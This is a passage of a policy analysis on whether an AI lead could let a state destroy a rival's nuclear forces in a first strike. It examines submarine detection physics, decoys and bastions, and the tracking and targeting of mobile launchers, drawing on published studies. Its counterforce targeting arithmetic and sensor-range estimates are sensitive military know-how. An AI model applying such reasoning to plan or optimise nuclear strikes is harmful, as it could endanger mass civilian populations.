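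A larger arsenal also requires a more thorough attack. If an attacker could tolerate ten surviving warheads, it would have to destroy about 96 percent of Britain's stockpile, 98 percent of China's and 99.8 percent of Russia's. These percentages are a little misleading because warheads are deployed in groups. A Chinese submarine carries about 12, a Russian one about 64 and an American one roughly 80 to 100, so the retaliation from a single missed submarine could vary widely in size.

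How hard China's arsenal would be to destroy depends on how much warning China had. It keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russian and Chinese mobile launchers sit in their garrisons in peacetime. An attacker that struck without warning would know where nearly all of China's nuclear forces were, apart from a few submarines. If China had dispersed its forces in a crisis, the attacker would have to search for 132 long-range launchers, up to 300 shorter-range ones and perhaps several submarines. A rival's open exit from an AI agreement might be enough to make China disperse its forces.

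The task also depends on which state leaves the agreement. If the United States left, it would have to attack Russia and China at about the same time, since an attack on one would alert the other. If China left, it would not have to find any mobile launchers, but it would face eight to ten American submarines at sea as well as British and French ones. It would also be short of warheads. About 120 of its 620 are for bombers and missiles that cannot reach the American mainland, and aiming just one at each American silo would use 450 of the remaining 500.

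### Pimpale's six requirements

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which Pimpale published in June 2026, sets out six things an attacker must achieve at once.

A disarming first strike has to prevent launch on warning, in which the rival fires its missiles when sensors report an attack, before the attack lands. This leaves the attacker little time. China's satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, according to a US Defense Department assessment cited by Kristensen and Korda. The attacker also has to locate every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes. It has to find the mobile launchers and track them until it can hit them. Silos are easy to find, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. The attacker's missile defences then have to stop whatever the rival still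 fires. Finally, the attacker's leaders have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, planners expected even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people through fallout.

An attacker would have to hit everything on this list at about the same time, because each part of the attack would warn the rest of the rival's forces. If it sank Russia's submarines a day before attacking the silos, Russia would probably have already launched the missiles in them, since it keeps those missiles ready to launch within minutes. A failure in one part of the attack could therefore make the whole attack fail, even if every other part succeeded.

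The requirements also affect one another. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to make the taboo easier to overcome, because they could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But a smaller warhead has to land closer to a silo to destroy it, so the attacker would have less room for error. The attacker's leaders would also have to believe the lower estimate of deaths, which nobody could check beforehand.

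Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has prevented states from meeting these requirements, and expects AI to lower that cost. Even then, everything would have to work on the same day.

### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose an attacker has to destroy ten submarines, about as many as the United States has at sea at any time. Only four or five of those are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, but others could be ready within hours or days, so the attacker would have to find them all. If it has a 0.95 chance of destroying each boat, and the chances are independent, its chance of destroying all ten is

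0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

There is a 0.32 chance that exactly one boat survives and a 0.09 chance that two or more do. To have a 0.99 chance of destroying every boat, the attacker would need a chance of about 0.999 against each one, which means failing about one time in 1,000 instead of one time in 20.

Destroying a submarine also takes three steps. The attacker has to find it, follow it until the moment of attack and hit it. If each step works 98.3 percent of the time, the chance of destroying the submarine is 0.95. For that chance to reach 0.999, each step would have to work about 99.97 percent of the time.

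Mobile launchers make the attacker's odds worse because there are so many of them. If an attacker had the same 0.95 chance of destroying each of Russia's 198 mobile launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be about one in 26,000. On average, ten would survive, carrying almost 30 warheads.

All of this assumes that the chances are independent, and in practice they would not be. A single breakthrough in sensing might expose every submarine, or a single countermeasure that the attacker had overlooked might hide them all. If the chance of destroying each boat is still 0.95, the chance of destroying all ten could be anything from 0.50, if the attacker never misses more than one, to 0.95, if the attacker always destroys either all of them or none.

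Shared causes can therefore make total success more likely, but they also make failure much worse. If the ten boats are either all destroyed or all survive, the attacker fails only one time in 20, but each failure leaves all ten boats, with 800 to 1,000 warheads in total. On average, half a boat still survives, but no government would base its plans on that average.

They also limit how much the attacker can gain from better technology. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has a countermeasure that hides all its boats, and that without it the attacker has a 0.999 chance of destroying each one. The chance of total success is then about 0.89. Better weapons and sensors of the same kind could never raise it above 0.90, because they would still fail if the countermeasure exists. The attacker would have to find out whether it does, which takes intelligence work as well as engineering.

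So multiplying probabilities for individual submarines can't settle the question. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows how hard total success is and that an attacker should worry most about mistakes that would affect its whole plan.

### Why an attacker would struggle to be sure

A state cannot rehearse a disarming strike, although it can test missiles and sensors separately. It could practise finding its own submarines, or follow a rival's in peacetime and check its results when they return to port. But it could not test whether everything would work within the same few minutes against a rival trying to survive. The rival would also have good reason to hold back some of its countermeasures until a war.

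Even the part of a first strike that a state can test, tracking submarines, would take a long time to test. To be 95 percent confident that it loses track of a submarine less than one time in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 checks in a row without a mistake. At one check a day on each of ten submarines, that would take 300 days, or nearly all of an 11-month lead. These checks would also provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones, because they would involve the same few submarines and sensors. For each check, the state would also need another way of knowing where the submarine was.

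On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani asks whether the president would accept without question a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. His advisers might find it hard to check the claim. If the system relied on patterns that human analysts couldn't see, they couldn't confirm its answer. Its users would have to take more on trust the further it surpassed people at this task.

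However, leaders don't always wait for certainty. A president who believed a rival was about to launch might order a strike that could leave some of the rival's weapons intact, because waiting looked worse. A secure state that wanted to exploit an AI lead would need much stronger evidence that a strike would work, since it could choose not to attack.

The United States may have come fairly close to being able to carry out a disarming first strike in the 1980s. A secret 1983 study indicated that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Pimpale adds that the United States could also detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines. The remaining submarines could still have fired. The United States never attacked, but that may have had more to do with not wanting a nuclear war than with doubts about the calculations, so the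 case is weak evidence about how much certainty leaders require.

Pimpale thinks a rival that saw it had no chance might give in without a fight, which would spare the leading state from having to strike. But to convince the rival, the leading state might need to reveal something about how it could find the hidden weapons, and the rival could use that information to hide them better. Pimpale expects the leading state's stronger AI to let it answer new countermeasures faster than the rival could develop them, but the leading state would have to regain confidence in its strike after each one. Building the capability in secret would avoid this problem, but the leading state could then coerce the rival only by revealing the capability or using it.

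### Could AI help the hider more than the seeker?

RAND researcher Edward Geist gives a more fundamental reason for doubt in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He argues that AI could thicken the fog of war because states can also use it to deceive. If AI helps an attacker interpret sensor data, it can also help a defender work out what false data would mislead the attacker. Geist also argues that some of the search problems may be intractable, meaning the computation they require grows so fast with their size that even a much better AI could not solve them.

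Deception has an advantage here because the defender only has to leave the attacker unsure. Winter-Levy mentions one method that needs no AI, playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. China has about 320 new silos, and the US Defense Department thinks China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. An attacker that could not tell which were loaded would have to hit them all. If Russia built three convincing decoys for each of its mobile launchers, an attacker would have 792 targets instead of 198.

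But the defender in this case is behind in AI. Its decoys might fool the systems it knows about but not the leading state's newer ones, which could compare a truck's appearance, heat, radio signals and movements over several weeks. The defender also cannot test its decoys against an AI it does not have. It might believe its submarines were well hidden when they were not, or lose faith in hiding places that were still good. The attacker's uncertainty helps deterrence, but the defender's uncertainty could lead it to put its forces on a more dangerous alert.

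The argument from intractability is harder to apply. Computer scientists usually prove that a problem is intractable by looking at the hardest cases as its size grows without limit. But an attacker needs to find only Russia's 13 missile submarines, and can use any shortcuts the real ocean allows. An approximate answer might be good enough. Missing information sets a stronger limit. If no sensor picked up any trace of a submarine, or if two possible positions would produce exactly the same data, the attacker could not work out where the submarine was, however capable its AI. But the attacker could get around that limit by building more and better sensors, so the limit depends on engineering and time as well as on mathematics.

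Geist's case is therefore more convincing as a reason for an attacker to hesitate than as a guarantee that weapons will stay hidden. During a short lead, the most important deceptions would be those the defender already had in place or could set up in weeks without advanced AI.

### How many surviving weapons would be too many?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a first strike fails if a single submarine survives, and Winter-Levy assumes this too. He says that a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one that escaped would probably deprive the attacker of "any meaningful notion of victory". This is close to Jervis's view, and it implies that a state needs only a few weapons it can count on.

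Some governments have acted as if they believed this. Britain relies on about 40 warheads aboard a single submarine, although it also has the United States as an ally. For decades, China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, and it still says it aims for the minimum force its security requires. But Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe that China now has the fastest-growing arsenal of any nuclear power. China's leaders may have become less sure that a small force would survive, or that a few surviving weapons would be enough.

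Others value damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from retaliation without expecting to prevent it entirely. Its supporters argue that deterrence may fail whatever a government does, and that in that case losing five cities would be terrible but far better than losing 100. They also think the ability to limit damage could help in a crisis, because a state that expects to lose less may be willing to run greater risks.

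Critics can reply that the rival would see this too. If it expected to lose most of its missiles to a first strike, it would have a reason to fire them early, and the state that had hoped to limit the damage might suffer more. The advantage in bargaining is also uncertain, because a president who expected to lose five cities might be nearly as frightened as one who expected to lose 50.

Pimpale thinks a great deal depends on whether an attacker would accept the loss of "a city or two", and suggests that authoritarian governments and states already at war might be more willing to. There is no direct evidence for this, since no government has ever knowingly accepted a nuclear attack on one of its cities in order to win. The reason for attacking probably matters at least as much as the type of government. A state that had left an AI agreement to get ahead would be risking its cities for extra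 power, so it would have much less reason to accept their loss than a state that believed it was about to be attacked.

Damage limitation can therefore be worth having without giving a state a decisive advantage. In peacetime, most governments would probably accept almost no damage in order to impose their will. They might accept more in a severe crisis, including one that began when a threatened rival tried to stop the AI programme.

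How much AI would have to improve a first strike depends on how many surviving weapons are enough to deter one. If better AI raised the chance of destroying each of ten submarines from 0.3 to 0.7, the average number of survivors would fall from seven to three. A supporter of damage limitation would see that as a large improvement, but the chance of destroying all ten would still be only about 3 percent. If one surviving submarine is enough to deter, AI that finds submarines more often gives a state little advantage until the state can find nearly all of them and prove that it has.

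The benefit of missile defence would depend on what the first strike missed. A defence that stopped nine in ten warheads would let through about one from a Chinese submarine, but about six from a Russian one.

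## Could AI make missile submarines findable?

Submarines would be the hardest part of a rival's force to destroy, because the attacker would first have to find them. Analysts disagree about whether AI could make them findable. Some expect better sensors, underwater drones and software to make the oceans "transparent", so that a navy could follow a submarine much as it now follows a surface ship. Others think seawater hides submarines too well for that.

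*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) makes a detailed case for the second view. Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Some of his reasons come from physics and would apply to any attacker. Others assume that both sides' technology improves at about the same pace, which would not be true if one had a large AI lead.

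### Detecting a submarine and keeping track of it

An attacker has to search an area, detect something that might be a submarine, identify it and then track it continuously until the attack. Mistakes at one stage make the next harder.

Detecting submarines is a statistical problem because a computer has to distinguish them from the noise of ships, waves and animals. Making the computer more sensitive helps it catch more submarines but also raises more false alarms. Submarines are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false contacts than real ones. Suppose a network divides 10 million square kilometres of ocean into a million cells and checks each one once a day. If it raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of them, it will produce about 1,000 false contacts a day. Even if it detected all ten submarines in the area, only about 1 percent of its contacts would be real.

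If the mistakes were independent, a second check would remove all but about one of the 1,000 false contacts. But a wreck that resembles a submarine today will still resemble one tomorrow, and the real submarine will have moved by then. AI could learn to recognise many of these recurring mistakes if it had enough data about them.

Tracking is harder still. At 5 knots, a submarine travels 120 nautical miles in a day, or about 222 kilometres. If the attacker loses it for 24 hours, it could be anywhere within

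π × (222 km)² ≈ 155,000 km².

In the network above, that circle would contain about 16 false contacts, so the attacker would have to work out which of 17 contacts was the submarine. After another day, there would be more than 250 possible paths. If the network checked every hour instead, the submarine could have moved only about 9 kilometres between checks, and a false contact would appear within that distance less than 3 percent of the time.

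A tracking program can reject paths that no submarine would take, and a better program would reject more. However, Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms are dense enough, a tracker can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. The threshold depends on the sensors, the noise and how the submarine moves, none of which a better program would change. AI would therefore probably help more by enabling better sensors or more frequent checks than by improving the analysis of the same data.

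### Listening for submarines

Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. According to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, light and radio waves travel between a few centimetres and 100 metres through water, while sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands.

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to listen for a submarine's machinery and propeller. It makes no sound that could warn the submarine, but it usually reveals the direction of the noise and not the distance. Its range depends heavily on the array of microphones and the submarine's speed. Stefanick reports Chinese navy estimates for the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide that Chinese submarines can use to reach the Pacific. An array towed behind an American ship would detect a slow submarine at one to six kilometres, and a much larger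 array on the seabed would detect it at five to 63 kilometres. The seabed array could hear a fast submarine from 50 to 90 kilometres away, but missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick cites as an example of how hard it has become for submarines to detect each other.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), a study in *International Security*, examines AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. It finds that only AI processing of passive sonar would improve detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

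A rough calculation suggests why progress would be gradual. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognise a signal four times fainter would double the sonar's range. A submarine that became four times quieter would cancel that gain. A change of season could too, since background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Navies can also hear fainter sounds by using longer arrays or listening for longer, but long arrays are awkward to carry, and listening for longer helps only to a limited extent because sound fluctuates as it travels.

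Published neural-network systems still do worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. According to Stefanick, the most successful ones combine neural networks with knowledge of ocean physics. Neural networks also need recordings to learn from. A navy can record its own submarines whenever it likes, but it presumably has the fewest recordings of the quietest foreign submarines, which it most needs to find.

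To show the scale of a search, Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, looking for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. His assumptions favour the hunters. They know which fifth of the area each boat is in, they detect everything within 10 kilometres, they have no false alarms and nobody tries to stop them. If the five boats stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, they can slip into water already searched, and the hunters need about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding any given boat. The chance that they have found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180.

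If AI doubled the detection range, the search would take 90 days instead of 180. Either would fit within an 11-month lead, so search time alone wouldn't protect the five boats. But each hunter would have to stay with its target after finding it. Knowing only the target's direction, the hunter would need to manoeuvre faster than the missile submarine without becoming audible, and keep this up while the rival's navy looked for it.

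### American tracking in the Cold War

The United States used to find Soviet missile submarines routinely. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, describes how American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, ready to attack them. They could do this because Soviet submarines were noisy, American ones were quiet, and the United States had been laying microphones on the seabed since the 1950s. An American attack submarine could also wait near a Soviet port and follow a submarine as it left, without having to search for it. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

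The advantage began to erode in the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, and it obtained technology to make them quieter. It also began keeping its missile submarines in "bastions", protected waters close to home. The erosion was slow, since Jeremiah's remark comes from a history of naval strategy under Ronald Reagan, and the United States still had 96 attack submarines to threaten the bastions in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely ever to regain such an advantage in quietness over Russia or China.

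This is the best evidence that a state can find most of a rival's missile submarines, and that the rival may not realise it for years. A leading state might gain a similar advantage if its AI discovered a way to detect submarines that nobody else knew about. But the American advantage depended on quiet submarines, seabed arrays and convenient geography, a combination that took years to put together and that software could not have replaced. The Soviet Union also needed years to build quieter submarines, though it could move its patrols closer to home much sooner.

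### Active sonar

As submarines became quieter, navies turned increasingly to active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. Being quiet doesn't prevent an echo, though a hull coating can absorb some of the pulse. But the submarine can detect the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the echo, so it has a chance to leave. In the Yellow Sea, an active sonar that Chinese researchers studied had a range of only about 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. Better processing could separate faint echoes from clutter, but the submarine would still detect the pulse.

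Navies can partly solve this problem by putting the transmitter and the receivers in different places. The submarine's crew can then tell where the pulse came from but not where the silent receivers are. The system works best near its owner's coast, where the owner can fix receivers to the seabed, drop more from aircraft and maintain them all. It would help China find American attack submarines in the Yellow Sea much more than it would help the United States find Chinese missile submarines there.

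### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A missile submarine's steel hull, about 170 metres long, distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft already carry magnetic sensors to confirm suspected submarines, but these work only within about a kilometre because the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. To double the range, a sensor would have to pick up a signal an eighth as strong.

Quantum magnetometers, which use the behaviour of atoms or electrons to measure very weak magnetic fields, might do better. Stefanick cites claims that some could detect a missile submarine at 6 kilometres, where its signal is 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometre. Even at that range, it would take almost 90,000 of them to cover 10 million square kilometres with no overlap. Software could extend the range somewhat by subtracting natural magnetic noise, but it couldn't change how quickly the signal fades with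 distance. A sensor that reacted to such weak signals would also be easier to fool with a decoy.

Electric fields from the metals in a hull are even less useful, since natural noise hides them beyond some tens of metres. Gravity measurements from ships and aircraft can't distinguish features smaller than 1 to 10 kilometres, and those from satellites are coarser still. A state could use short-range magnetic sensors to guard the entrance to a port or a narrow strait, but not to search an ocean.

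### Pimpale's satellite proposal

Pimpale thinks a state could search an ocean from above, using a large constellation of radar satellites to look for the wakes of moving submarines and satellites with lasers to find stationary ones. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, since he accepts that the satellites would see it only from time to time. He thinks AI could make this affordable by the mid-2030s by cutting the cost of military hardware by about 90%.

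Radar can't penetrate seawater, so it has to detect a submarine's effect on the surface. A moving submarine leaves turbulence and small changes in temperature behind it, and these can spread upwards and alter the waves. Wind roughens the sea and hides this wake, which weakens Pimpale's expectation that radar satellites will keep watch regardless of the weather, although radar does work through cloud. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell dramatically if the wind was high, if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the radar was far away relative to its speed, as it would be on a satellite. American and Soviet researchers worked on this from the 1970s, and Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar can reliably find a slow, deep missile submarine in the open ocean. More satellite images would help little if the wake never reached the surface in a recognisable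 form.

Pimpale says that some lasers could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, which covers typical operating depths. That is twice the limit that *Climate Change and Military Power* gives for light and radio waves. Each metre of water removes a fixed share of the remaining light, on the way down and on the way back. So if one photon in a million returned from 100 metres, only about one in a trillion would return from 200. A better program could extract more information from the photons that returned, but it couldn't recover the ones that were lost.

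Stefanick estimates that the satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts. The satellite would travel at about 7,000 metres a second and might need three pulses on a submarine 10 metres wide to distinguish it from the background, so the laser would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second. Each pulse would carry one joule, roughly the minimum in a published model. Laser weapons are more powerful, starting at about 10 kilowatts.

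Even this laser would search slowly. If every submarine lay across the satellite's path, showing its full length of 170 metres, the satellite could search about 1.2 square kilometres a second. It would need nearly 100 days above a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres to search it once, and it would spend about 98 percent of its time over other parts of the Earth. Searching the area once a day would therefore take roughly 5,000 satellites. SpaceX already has more communications satellites than that in orbit, and cheaper manufacturing could overcome this kind of obstacle.

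Clouds are a harder problem because they scatter laser light, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and almost 80 percent of the time. If four days in five were cloudy, the satellites would get a clear view every five days on average. In five days, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of almost 4 million square kilometres, 25 times the area it could reach in one day.

The drones would have to fill these gaps. Pimpale sees autonomy as their main limitation and expects AI to improve it, which seems reasonable. But the drones would also run out of energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese design study of a large drone with an advanced power source that could travel 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots. It could follow a slow submarine for about 12 days at that speed, but would last little more than a day at twice the speed.

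Other drones would have to take over, and nobody would know in advance where. Stefanick assumes a drone could signal to another 10 kilometres away. To have a replacement always within reach, the attacker would need about 100,000 drones spread across 10 million square kilometres, plus many more in transit or under repair. Longer endurance wouldn't reduce that number much, because the number depends on how far the drones can communicate. A signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres would probably also alert the submarine's crew. If the drones had to use quieter signals that carried only 5 kilometres, the attacker would need 400,000.

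Cheaper manufacturing might make it possible to build the thousands of satellites in Pimpale's plan, and perhaps even the drones, but it would do little about wind, cloud, depth or the noise of the drones' signals. The plan would be most dangerous to a submarine that was shallow, moving fast or close to its port, and a well-trained crew would try to avoid these conditions for long periods.

### The case for transparent oceans

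*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Australian National University, is the best-known forecast that submarines will become findable. It looks ahead to the 2050s. It argues that nobody can predict science in detail more than about a decade ahead, so it considers broad fields such as computing, batteries and ocean modelling, and its forecast doesn't depend on any of the particular sensors described above. It describes a hypothetical dense network of sensors that would compare the real ocean with a detailed computer model and detect anomalies, including chemical traces, biological changes and particles from a submarine's reactor.

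At a workshop in 2019, Bradbury and colleagues judged how strongly progress in each field would drive progress in the others. They then added opinions drawn from scientific papers and used Intelfuze, a program developed for intelligence analysts, to combine everything. They concluded that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s, and that better ways of hiding would reduce the probability only from "very likely" to "likely".

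The result depends heavily on those judgements. One was that if new sensors could detect the next generation of quiet submarines, there was a 90 percent chance that ocean sensing could detect large objects underwater. That condition assumes most of what Stefanick and Sanchez doubt. Another was that even if submarines had technology good enough to avoid detection, there was a 25 percent chance that the oceans would be transparent. That is surprisingly high, since the study defines a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect submarines. The study also covers only detection, whereas a disarming first strike requires continuous tracking.

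According to Asia Times, David Stupples, a British professor of electronic and radio engineering, expects transparency much sooner and thinks AI that combines data from many sensors could bring it about in the mid-2030s. The same article mentions Chinese claims that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reply that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. China has a national research programme called Transparent Ocean. More broadly, Horowitz (2026) told a commission of the US Congress that China is expanding its undersea forces to undermine American superiority.

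*AI below the waterline* (Brookings, September 2026), by Bruce Jones and David G. Victor, finds that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now". As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the argument, these laws sharply limit "kill webs", networks of connected devices that find and attack targets, so stealth will matter more underwater than connectivity. Drones and sensors on land can share what they see by radio within moments, but underwater they have to use cables, send slow sound signals that others can hear, or come up to the surface, where the rival can see them.

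The sceptics have by far the stronger case on known sensors, because they can say what limits each one and roughly by how much. Their case is weaker for sensors that don't exist yet. Stefanick himself urges the United States to keep studying ocean physics, in case it misses some new combination of effects that would reveal its submarines. An AI that was much better than people at physics might find such a combination. But even if it made sensing research ten times faster, 20 years of progress would still take two years, and the leading state would then have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

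### Protection in home waters

Stefanick's second main argument is that new technology will help defenders more than attackers, at least near the defender's coast. Russia and China can run cables to seabed sensors, recharge drones at docking stations and cover the area with aircraft and air defences. An attacker has to bring all its equipment with it and stay hidden. Russia has been building a seabed sonar system called Harmony. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

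An attack submarine that enters a bastion is also the target of a search. Suppose the defender's sensors find attack submarines at an average rate *a*, and an attack submarine finds missile submarines at a rate *b*. The chance that the defender makes the first discovery is

*P* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the defender had enough sensors to make *a* three times as large as *b*, it would find the intruder first 75 percent of the time. If five attack submarines were each looking for a different missile submarine, the chance that all five would find their targets before being found would be about one in 1,000. An attack submarine that found its target would still be in danger, because the missile submarine could follow a planned route past its own side's sensors, exposing any submarine trailing it. This was called "delousing" in the Cold War. China and Russia also have large stocks of naval mines,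 including some they could lay near their ports and control remotely.

Decoys would slow the attacker further. Shallow water filters out the high frequencies that help distinguish a recording from a real submarine, so even a crude decoy can be convincing at a distance. Russia's Surrogat, a large underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. If a hunter met a decoy after every ten hours of searching and spent ten hours investigating it, its search would take twice as long. Defenders can also jam sensors with noise or false targets. Laser satellites would be especially easy to jam, because so little light returns from deep water that a weak light at the surface could hide it. Jamming a radar satellite convincingly is harder, since the defender needs to know exactly where the satellite is.

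Stefanick expects AI to benefit the defender too. Fixed sensors can record the same stretch of sea for years, which gives AI more data about the normal background. Generative AI could also produce better decoy sounds. He considers this an improvement on existing methods rather than a revolution.

But much of this argument assumes that both sides' sensors and software improve at a similar pace. That is sensible for ordinary competition but might not hold after one state had left an AI agreement. The leading state's AI might learn to recognise the decoys, plan routes around the seabed sensors or design drones quiet enough to pass them. The defender would still have shorter supply lines, air defences and mines, and noise in the water would still hamper the attacker. A long AI lead would therefore probably make a bastion less safe without letting the attacker search it freely.

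### Which submarines are most exposed?

China's missile submarines are the most exposed, mainly because most of them are usually in port, where satellites can see them. They are also probably the noisiest of the three fleets. In 2009 American naval intelligence judged China's Jin-class missile submarines easier to detect than Russian attack submarines designed in the Cold War. China has since improved them, and in 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer, James Fanell, told Congress that they were not loud enough to be found with high certainty once a crisis had begun. He wanted the US Navy to follow each one from the moment it left port. China has only about one on patrol at a time, so the United States might be able to do that today without advanced AI. It would be much harder if China sent out several at once, particularly during a crisis over Taiwan, when the navy would need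 its attack submarines elsewhere.

Russia's newer missile submarines are closer to American ones in quietness. American naval intelligence has assessed the Borei class as only slightly noisier than Russia's Severodvinsk attack submarine, which an American general described in 2021 as nearly on a par with American boats. Russia's missile submarines patrol parts of the Barents Sea, the Kara Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk that cover about 3 million square kilometres, about the same area as China's patrol waters. Noise from heavy shipping also helps to hide them, and background noise in the Barents Sea has been rising roughly tenfold every decade. But Russia's northern bases are now within 200 kilometres of NATO territory, because Finland has joined the alliance.

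American submarines are the hardest to find. The Ohio class is probably the quietest in the world, and it can use tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific without needing escorts. If China left the agreement and had ten attack submarines as good as those in Stefanick's example, they would need about five years, instead of 180 days, to have the same 95 percent chance of finding any one American boat. A real search would probably take longer, because the example assumes the hunters can hear a submarine 10 kilometres away.

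Climate change will slowly alter these comparisons. *Climate Change and Military Power* simulates how sound travelled in six areas of ocean between 1970 and 1999 and how it might travel between 2070 and 2099, when changes in temperature and salinity could weaken sound more over a given distance. Detection could become significantly harder in the Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay, and moderately harder in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea. The study finds only modest changes near Tenerife and no significant increase in sound loss in the South China Sea, where China's submarines patrol. These effects would take decades, so they would make almost no difference during an AI lead of a year or two. But they make forecasts for the 2050s less reliable if those forecasts assume the ocean will stay the same.

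## Could AI expose mobile launchers and silo-based missiles?

Land-based missiles are much easier to find than submarines. Radar satellites can detect mobile launchers through cloud and darkness, and silos don't move. Russia and China still expect some of these missiles to be usable after an attack begins. Mobile launchers may survive because the attacker doesn't know where they are when it strikes, and silo-based missiles may survive because they can take off before the attacker's warheads arrive. AI could help a lot with finding the launchers, but it could do very little to stop the silo-based missiles from taking off in time.

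### How far a launcher can move between sightings

Once launchers leave their garrisons, their crews can hide them under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. The crews can drive between hiding places in short bursts, at night or under heavy cloud. Lalwani explained on 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to track all the launchers deep inside enemy territory and destroy them within minutes or hours.

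Aircraft and drones can't follow the trucks in peacetime without violating the rival's airspace, and in wartime air defences would shoot at them. That leaves mainly satellites, which see most places only from time to time. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher, which then drives off at 60 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. After *t* hours it could be anywhere within an area of

*A* = π × (60*t*)² square kilometres.

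An attacker that has lost sight of a launcher can still try to destroy everything within the area the launcher could have reached since. The table shows how many warheads this would take for China's 132 long-range launchers, assuming that each warhead covers 30 square kilometres.

| Minutes since last sighting | Area in square kilometres | Warheads needed for one launcher | Warheads needed for all 132 |
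|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 3 | about 400 |
| 10 | 314 | 11 | about 1,450 |
| 30 | 2,827 | 95 | about 12,500 |
| 60 | 11,310 | 377 | about 50,000 |

On these assumptions, the United States could use its 1,770 deployed warheads to attack every launcher if it had seen each one in the past ten minutes, but not if it had last seen them half an hour ago. The example makes the task look somewhat harder than it is, because launchers mostly keep to roads, which bend, and some of the areas would overlap. But it also leaves out Russia's 198 launchers and all the silos, which would need warheads too.

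A mobile launcher can keep moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a launcher whose location was known when the attacker fired could be 30 kilometres away when the warhead landed. To hit it, even an attacker with perfect tracking would need weapons that arrived sooner or could change course on the way.

### What better analysis would add

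The case that AI could improve tracking is strongest for mobile launchers. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and other data than its analysts can process. It probably also has information about the weight and speed of China's launchers, and many pictures of them, since China parades them through Beijing. Evidence of where a launcher has gone may therefore already be in data that no one has analyzed, whereas a submarine may leave no trace that any sensor can detect.

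AI that could read everything might work out which roads can bear a launcher's weight, where its crews tend to stop and how long they stay. If this ruled out nine-tenths of the area a launcher could have reached, an attacker striking half an hour after the last sighting would need about ten warheads for each launcher instead of 95. Without the AI, it would need about as many if the sighting were nine and a half minutes old.

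The United States has worked for years on using AI to analyse surveillance data. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used algorithms to pick out targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. A later American research programme aimed to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary was preparing to launch a missile. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) treats the search for launchers as a leading example of how AI, drones and data analytics are changing warfare.

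A rival might not notice such an improvement, because it can count new satellites but can't see that the other side has become better at analyzing existing images. A state that had just left an AI agreement could get somewhat better at finding launchers within weeks, without building anything. However, its rival would know about the exit and could start hiding its launchers better as a precaution.

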